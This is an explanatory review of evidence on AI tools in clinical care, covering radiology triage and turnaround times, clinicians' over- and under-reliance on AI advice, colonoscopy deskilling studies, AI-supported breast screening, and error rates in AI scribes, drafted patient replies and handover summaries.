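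Earlier studies of lung clots, which Thompson and colleagues summarise, disagree about how much time AI saves. Batra's team found a saving of 12 minutes. Schmuelling's found 7 minutes and Rothenberg's about 8, but either result could be due to chance. For clots that turn up on scans done for another reason, Topff's team saw the median reporting time fall from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while Savage's team found no significant change.

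AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that Savage and colleagues also tested a tool for brain bleeds at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, on 9,954 scans from 7,371 patients. Aidoc made the tool, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, and also made Chicago's lung-clot tool. In *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*, Enesco writes that reports on scans with bleeding took a mean of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

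Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how long scans already waited. A tool can save days if scans sit unread for days, but very little time if a radiologist can read them within minutes. It also can't shorten the time spent writing and signing a report. Savage's result for unexpected lung clots doesn't obviously fit this explanation, so other differences between the departments or tools may also matter.

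Some large reductions in turnaround time come from changes other than the reading order. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists in Singapore to report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, the radiologists reported the same X-rays from a list sorted by AI, using a tool that also helped write the reports. The mean time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. It fell from 826 to 88 even for X-rays classed as normal, which had the lowest priority. Reordering alone could not have made the lowest-priority reports faster. The median time spent on each report also fell, from two minutes to 32 seconds, so the radiologists got through the whole list sooner.

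### When a faster report does not lead to faster care

The best evidence on what happens after the report comes from LungIMPACT, which tested AI on chest X-rays requested by GPs at five English hospital trusts. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, calls it the largest randomised trial of its kind. Researchers randomised weekdays, five in each fortnight, to AI triage or routine care (*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*). On triage days, X-rays with findings suspicious of lung cancer went for immediate reporting.

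In a trial of AI that prioritised chest X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, a statement from the hospital trust UHB. But *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, the trial report, analysed 93,326 X-rays and found that patients waited a median of 53 days for their next test, a CT scan, with or without prioritisation. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

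Even if patients had been diagnosed the full 13 hours sooner, a 46-day wait would have been about 1% shorter. A hospital could calculate this before buying the tool. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the researchers advised against using AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. It also reports that the NHS expects patients with a suspicious X-ray to have a CT scan within 72 hours, but that hospitals struggle to meet this standard.

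Under the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, patients could wait for their results and have a CT scan the same day "if possible", but UCLH states that the trial did not change the usual care pathway. An earlier trial suggests that a prompt CT scan matters more than the order in which X-rays are reported. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), immediate reports by radiographers halved the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, probably because patients went quickly to CT. The two trials differed in other ways, but a hospital that wants faster diagnoses should probably reserve some same-day CT appointments and let whoever reports the X-ray book them.

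Time saved early on is more likely to lead to earlier treatment when a team is ready to act. In one evaluation cited by the 2026 review, a tool that detects blocked brain arteries was associated with alerting the stroke team 22 minutes sooner and with starting the procedure to reopen the artery 23 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival.

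## Testing how clinicians rely on right and wrong advice

When an AI tool's output reaches the right clinician, she still has to decide whether to believe it. One possible error is automation bias, which means following the tool's advice, or assuming that no alert means no problem, when other available evidence shows that the tool is wrong. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means ignoring or overruling correct advice.

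Researchers test how clinicians rely on an AI tool's advice by giving them cases with known correct answers. The advice is wrong in some cases, either because the researchers planted errors or because the tool made its own. The researchers then record how often clinicians accept and reject right and wrong advice. A high acceptance rate for right advice means little by itself, since a clinician who accepted everything would get a perfect score on that measure.

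In the most informative tests, doctors give an answer before they see the advice. Researchers can then look at the cases where a doctor and the tool disagreed, and see whether she changed her answer. If she had already found a fracture that the tool also reports, her agreement with it doesn't show how much she relies on it.

### How a clinician and a tool can do worse than the tool alone

Suppose a tool's advice is right 95% of the time. Clinicians accept 80% of its wrong advice and reject 5% of its right advice, and every rejection of right advice ends in an error. If they reach the correct answer whenever they reject wrong advice, 10,000 cases would turn out like this:

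| Advice | Clinicians accept it | Clinicians reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (9,500 cases) | 9,025 correct decisions | 475 errors |
| Wrong (500 cases) | 400 errors | 100 correct decisions |

Together, the clinicians and the tool make 875 errors in 10,000 cases (8.75%), compared with 500 (5%) for the tool alone. The clinicians correct 100 of the tool's errors but add 475 by rejecting right advice. They reject only one in 20 pieces of right advice, but right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice. To match the tool's accuracy while still correcting 100 of its errors, they would have to reject no more than about 1% of its right advice.

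Making clinicians more sceptical could therefore increase errors. If a training course reduced the share of wrong advice they accepted from 80% to 60%, but raised the share of right advice they rejected from 5% to 8%, the error rate would rise to 10.6%.

This doesn't mean a hospital should remove the clinician. If she made errors in 15% of cases without the tool, working with it would still make her much safer. The example also counts every rejection of right advice as an error, although a doctor who turns down a suggested antibiotic may choose another that works just as well. It gives all errors equal weight, whether they lead to an unnecessary scan or a missed stroke.

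### Following bad advice

An early experiment with mammograms found very strong automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

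These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. The share of wrong suggestions, 12 in 40, was also far higher than in real products. If one suggestion in 50 had been wrong and the very experienced readers had responded the same way, they would have rated about 82% of all the mammograms correctly instead of 71%. But they might have responded differently, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

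Clinicians can also trust a tool too much when it flags nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025, tested written advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

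Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the unadjusted difference on the flawed ones was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which presumably diluted the effect. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

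Doctors also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If a hospital replaces phone calls to colleagues with an AI tool, its doctors may therefore follow the tool's wrong advice much as they followed wrong advice from colleagues.

### Leaving out good advice

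Under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, but it may explain why doctors with access to a strong model often do worse than the model alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions.

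In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with newer models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 US generalist doctors to write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Those who used the AI exchanged only 1.8 messages with it per case on average, and they left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did.

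The scoring probably exaggerates the problem. Plans lost marks for omitting counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may consider too obvious to write down or someone else's responsibility. Most of the cases were also low-urgency, so the result may not hold for a patient deteriorating on a ward.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) give another reason why clinicians may make little use of a tool. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of sepsis treatment decisions, they argue that conventional tools are often most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need them least. The patient loses nothing if a doctor ignores advice because she has already reached the same conclusion.

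To assess clinicians' reliance on advice fairly, a study has to measure how often the same people reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched from a wrong answer to the tool's right one 64.3% of the time, and kept a right answer when the tool was wrong 64.6% of the time.

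The doctors made the wrong choice in about a third of the disagreements where the tool was right and about a third of those where it was wrong. They still gained overall because the tool was right in 171 disagreements and wrong in only 48. The same habits would have been harmful with a tool that was wrong more often than the doctors.

A trial in lung pathology had a more realistic error rate. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). In 477 readings (9.1%), the pathologist was wrong without AI and right with it. Even if all 120 wrong outputs had misled pathologists who would otherwise have been right, far more readings would have been corrected than made wrong. Some of the 477 corrections may have been due to chance, because people don't always give the same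 answer when they read a slide twice.

### Finding polyps without AI after getting used to it

Clinicians who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

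Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using such software routinely. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

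Critics have given several reasons not to read this as a loss of skill:

- The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that heavier workloads could have lowered the detection rate, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.
- Other changes in the departments, such as new workflows, may have affected detection.
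- Three months seems short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.
- One doctor told The Hospitalist that his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance.

The last objection is weak, because the study pooled 19 doctors and chance variation largely averages out across them. The increase in workload is a more serious objection, because the study had no comparison group whose workload rose as much without AI. Whether the cause is habit or skill makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, but it affects how a hospital should respond, because habits may be easier to reverse.

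van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argue that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. For example, they might watch less closely for polyps and take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. This would be acceptable as long as they could still work safely when the tool failed. The letter recommends regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate audits of results with and without it. The audits would at least reveal a decline, but the letter offers no evidence that the practice sessions prevent one. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

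A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
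| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. This group's "after" figure is misleading because three doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in that phase. Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

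Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. That would be of little help to a hospital whose software fails suddenly, because its doctors would probably have been using AI until then, like the doctors in Poland.

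The Norwegian result also offers only limited reassurance. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

### Breast screening with AI support

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in routine breast screening, did not show the harm that might be expected if clinicians rely on AI as badly as some of these experiments suggest. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity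 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Among 105,934 women | With AI support | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures come from Sánchez's review, which also reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds. Their rate would probably have risen if radiologists had often trusted the AI when it failed to flag visible cancers. The rate was slightly lower, although the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

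MASAI compared two ways of organising screening. It did not plant errors or report how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong, so it does not show that they resisted wrong advice. The radiologists could have accepted most of the AI's errors and still found more cancers if those errors were rare and the correct marks helped. The trial covered one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

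Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, but checking a fluently written diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. It is consistent with the contrast between MASAI and the Goh trial, though those studies also differed in their people, tasks and software.

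### Remedies for misplaced reliance

Explanations are a popular remedy, but their results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which looked at explanations or displays of confidence. In 38 of the 53, these features made the output easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. But 22 of the 53, including some of those 38, found that the format mattered and that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

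Average accuracy can rise even if explanations do nothing to protect clinicians from wrong advice. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), directly tested whether explanations provide this protection. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the tool's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the tool's answer convincing may have been more willing to think the sources supported it. The difference is still large enough that a hospital shouldn't treat a list of sources as a safeguard.

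*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) is more encouraging. Doctors made fewer trust errors (over-reliance or rejection of correct output) with a model whose tool use they could verify than with one that only reasoned. The models also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of being able to check the steps.

There is less evidence on confidence displays alone. Strong and colleagues counted them together with explanations, so their totals don't separate the two effects. A confidence score can help only if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 90% of outputs marked "90% certain" are correct. A hospital can check this on stored cases. Even then, the 10% that are wrong would look trustworthy, and clinicians might check them less carefully than they would without a score.

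All the doctors in the 2025 trial had completed a training course, but it did not prevent automation bias. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse. A hospital that pays for training should test staff before and after it with both right and wrong advice, because a course that only warns about AI errors could make them more likely to reject right advice.

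Asking clinicians to answer before they see the advice has no clear advantage in accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised doctors to use AI as a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and neither clearly beat the AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every doctor answered first but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the tool was wrong. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

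Answering first is still useful because it records what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether the tool changed her mind.

Based on these results, none of the four remedies is reliable enough to justify buying a tool that is often wrong. A hospital would do better to choose a more accurate tool whose outputs staff can check quickly, and to use training or explanations as a supplement.

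### Reliance on a busy ward

Laboratory participants usually work through one case at a time, without phone calls or other patients waiting. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, suggests that tests under these conditions can miss a decline in AI's benefit over the day. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of each day's first three procedures but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%. General tiredness doesn't easily explain the drop with AI, because it would presumably have affected the unaided examinations too. A test on fresh doctors would have shown only the early ten-point benefit.

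Experiments can also exaggerate how readily clinicians adopt AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the doctors hadn't copied the AI. But if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, the notes would look similar even if some doctors had relied on it heavily. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

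Researchers have started to make their tests more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gave doctors spoken suggestions while they were questioning the patient, and found signs of over-reliance. But a simulation lasts only an hour or two, so it can't show how trust changes over months of using a tool that is nearly always right. Wu and colleagues warn that greater accuracy may make clinicians less likely to notice the errors that remain.

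Asking staff how much they trust a tool is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In Strong and colleagues' review, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on self-reports. A nurse may say she always checks the AI's advice but accept it unchecked when three patients need her at once.

A hospital can measure reliance in live care by recording the clinician's first answer, the tool's advice, the clinician's final decision and the eventual diagnosis. But at the lung pathology tool's error rate of 2.3%, a department would need about 2,200 cases to collect 50 wrong outputs. Deliberately adding wrong advice in live care would endanger patients, but the hospital could add it to old cases and ask staff to work through a few of them at the end of a night shift.

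## Checking notes, replies and handover summaries written by AI

Following wrong advice from an AI tool leads a doctor to one bad decision, but a mistake in an AI-written note she signs may mislead other staff for years, because they will read the note as her own account of the visit. AI scribes, the note-writing software now common in US hospitals, therefore depend on doctors checking each draft before signing it. Hospitals rely on the same kind of check for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and for AI summaries used at handover.

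### From writing to checking

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thinks writing a note is probably more mentally active than reading over a draft. In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), he describes how a doctor who types her own note has to recall each fact, and may realise halfway through a sentence that she forgot to ask something.

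A clinician checking an AI draft has to notice wrong statements and remember missing facts. Some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a clinic using a scribe in Dutch, describes the software turning the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. Another draft advised a patient to "continue chemotherapy" after the patient mentioned having had cancer. That error is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary medical advice. A missing fact is even harder to notice because the draft contains no cue to look for it.

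Most drafts contain no dangerous mistake, which makes it hard to stay alert when checking them. Wachter said that no human would give the 50th note their full attention after 49 perfect ones. About 70% of UCSF's doctors use an AI scribe, and the hospital has no technical way to confirm that a doctor has read a note before signing it.

Long drafts also take longer to check. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) describes an English pilot, based on interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observation. One GP said it took five minutes to read the AI's account of a patient's last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. A few users found that AI summaries did not help them remember the patient as their own notes did. A doctor who waits until the evening to check a draft may therefore remember little of the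 visit to check it against.

Seuren, Williams and Cresswell reviewed the research on scribes in *Beyond productivity* (2026) and argued that the tools turn doctors from authors into editors. Lucas Seuren also warned, in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, that patients' stories could be lost. A transcript leaves out gestures and silences, for example, though a pause before an answer may tell a doctor a lot. These concerns are plausible, but researchers have measured few of them. Only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical studies, and the review's account of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, according to Medical Economics.

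### How one wrong line spreads

Suppose a patient takes aspirin and apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers her risk of a stroke. Her GP tells her to stop the apixaban, then corrects himself and tells her to stop the aspirin and stay on the apixaban. The AI scribe writes "stop apixaban". A month later she breaks her hip.

| Document or decision | What it contains | Why nobody catches the mistake |
|---|---|---|
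| Visit note | "Stop apixaban" | The GP remembers discussing both drugs, and the rest of the note is right |
| Referral to a heart clinic | "No longer takes apixaban" | Software drafts the letter from the note, and a secretary finds that the two agree |
| Handover summary after the fall | "Not on blood thinners" | An AI tool summarises the note and the letter, and the night doctor sees that both support it |
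| Choice of anaesthetic | An injection near the spine | The anaesthetist relies on the summary and doesn't ask the patient, who took apixaban that morning |

The injection could cause bleeding that presses on her spinal cord. This example is invented, but scribes do make such mistakes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists their predictable faults, which include keeping a statement that the speaker later corrected. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial scribes recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted that statement, but this happened in only one of the consultations they tested.

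The scribe's line is a model error, because the recording included the correction. The GP's signature is a failure of review. The software that wrote the letter and the handover summary made no model error, because its output matched the data it had. The summary would therefore pass a test that compared it with the record, and a more accurate summary tool would repeat the same mistake. The three documents appear to confirm one another independently, but all three depend on one line in the first note.

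An AI scribe can also pass on other people's errors. Rabotin (2026) found that scribes carried interpreters' errors into the notes of simulated English and Spanish visits. If an interpreter mistranslates a dose and the scribe records the interpreter's words correctly, the note will still give the wrong dose.

To stop an error from spreading, somebody has to check it against a source that does not depend on the first note. On the ward, staff could ask the patient what she took that morning, look at the packets she brought, or phone the pharmacy that supplies her drugs.

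### Errors in the drafts

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to five digital scribes. They compared the scribes' transcripts with professional transcripts, and the notes with a list of key facts for each case. One product, E, was free and did not produce a full transcript.

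| Average per visit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the transcript | 6.5 | 6.3 | 20.9 | 22.1 | – |
| Key facts missing or wrong in the note | 16.7% | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.3% | 46.1% |

Across the five products, 26.3% of key facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76% of the errors. Products C and D made more than three times as many transcript errors as A and B, but their notes were about as accurate as B's, because only about a fifth of transcript errors affected the notes. A hospital that chose a scribe for its transcription accuracy could therefore get notes no better than another product's. But drug names need particular care, because many of the medication errors appeared to start in the transcript.

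Thirteen errors could have caused severe harm or death, and nine of them involved omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned to admit the patient and start antibiotics immediately. Product E's note stated that the doctor would consider admission, and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

Nobody edited these drafts, so the study measured the model's errors, not failures of review. Biro (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, recommends assessing separately how the software, the screen on which clinicians check its output, and the workplace affect the final note. A better microphone might prevent a misheard drug name, but it won't stop doctors from signing notes without reading them.

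The vendors may have improved their products since Anderson and colleagues tested them in the winter of 2024–25. In mid-2026, Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, then used AI models to find possible errors in the notes and try to refute them. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that the models did not refute. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to patient records, and such access would have prevented some mistakes. When invented identities and dates were excluded, the share of notes with errors was 24.8%.

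Clinicians who checked samples of the surviving errors agreed with 32 out of 33. But the count depended heavily on how strict the AI reviewer was. In a test by Fox and colleagues, one model accepted 9.3% of a sample of possible errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. Two vendors' published error rates could easily differ because their reviews were not equally strict. A hospital comparing two products should run the same visits through both and have the same people judge the notes by the same written rules.

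Doctors' own notes contain mistakes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes about the same visits. A fair evaluation therefore compares AI notes with the notes a hospital already has rather than with perfect ones.

### What doctors report from real visits

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis rated 356 AI-written drafts of notes from their own clinics. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included information in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not advised.

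The doctors usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they could have failed to notice that it left out details they had forgotten themselves. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer drafts than the project team asked for.

Complaints from users show what goes wrong but not how often. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors at a large US hospital system sent through an AI scribe's app. The doctors used the scribe for 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of them (0.93%). After Dai and colleagues removed 77 comments that did not concern safety, 18.5% of the rest were about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Their safety category was broad and included complaints about wording and formatting.

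Doctors' comments can miss problems in the notes, so they don't show that fewer than 1% of the notes had problems. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments, while one sent 151. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. She may also not have noticed it.

### Doctors who checked replies with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors only if they know which drafts are wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty reply unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

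One draft reply gave general advice about stomach viruses when the message described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. A doctor who read only the draft would have found nothing odd, because the evidence of danger was in the message. Another draft missed signs of a blood clot. The doctor had to reconsider the patient's symptoms to catch these two errors, while careful proofreading could catch the other two, a misspelled drug and outdated vaccine guidance.

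Automation bias, which also affects diagnosis, may explain some of the misses. The experiment doesn't show how many of the same problems the doctors would have missed when writing their own replies. It was a simulation, and doctors may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained serious errors, and doctors may be less alert when errors are rarer.

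*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with primary care patients found that drafts could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

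Checking can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and medicine, cites a study in which human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition reproduces what someone said, so the person checking mostly has to spot wrong words. An AI scribe also omits some of what was said, so its errors are probably harder to catch.

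### Summaries for people who have not met the patient

The person reading a handover summary often knows nothing else about the patient, so she can't tell what is missing. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, tested summaries for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Three emergency doctors compared AI-written and doctor-written notes for 50 patients. Assuming that nobody would edit the notes, they rated the AI ones an average of 4.06 out of 5 for safety and the doctors' 4.50.

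The doctors had little concern about invented facts in the AI-written notes. They were more concerned about missing information, which they judged could cause harm at the second most serious of five levels in 8.7% of their ratings. They gave faulty logic the same level in 7.3% of ratings. No doctor-written note had gaps or faulty logic that serious.

Automated scores gave the opposite result, with the AI notes ahead of the doctors' notes. The scores measured how closely each note matched reference summaries that the team had prepared. The team had trained the model on summaries prepared in the same way, so the comparison favoured the model. A hospital that saw only those scores would have thought the AI notes were better.

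Hartman and colleagues used Llama 2, which is now several generations old. Song, Park and colleagues had better results with a newer model in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025). Emergency doctors wrote discharge notes in a median of 32.0 seconds with AI drafts and 69.5 seconds without them, and the notes written with AI drafts were more complete and correct.

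Newer models still leave things out. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted relevant information from 25 of 100 clinical summaries but invented information in only two. If an AI tool summarises the chart for a nursing handover, the nurse going off duty should therefore add what is missing while she still remembers it, including any worry not yet in the record.

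### The time saved

The largest comparison, a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US health systems, reported modest time savings in April 2026. Clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to Medical Economics. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks. Their time in the record system outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

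If a doctor sees 20 patients in those eight hours, she saves 48 seconds per patient. That figure already accounts for whatever checking she does now. If the hospital asked her to check each note for another minute, she would spend more time on documentation than before she had the scribe.

Smaller studies report widely varying time savings. Cresswell cites a five-week trial in Pennsylvania in which time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per visit. The cardiology clinic saved about 30% of its documentation time. But staff in the English pilot reported no material time savings overall, partly because they had to add drug doses and other details that the scribe had missed.

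AI scribes have benefits besides saving time. Doctors in several studies said they could look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and about 90% of the UCSF doctors who use a scribe say they love it, Wachter told Medical Economics. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating scribes, concludes that the gains in efficiency and well-being are real but smaller and more variable than early reports suggested. A hospital can reasonably buy a scribe for these benefits, but it shouldn't fill the saved time with extra appointments before it knows how long doctors need to check the notes properly.

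### What to verify before signing

A doctor can't give every sentence the same attention, so she should start with the parts of the note that other people will act on.

| Part of the note | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Allergies | The existing record and the patient's answer |
| Drugs, including name, dose, frequency and whether to start or stop | The prescription she issued and the patient's current medicines |
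| Diagnoses | Her own conclusion, since the patient may have been talking about a relative |
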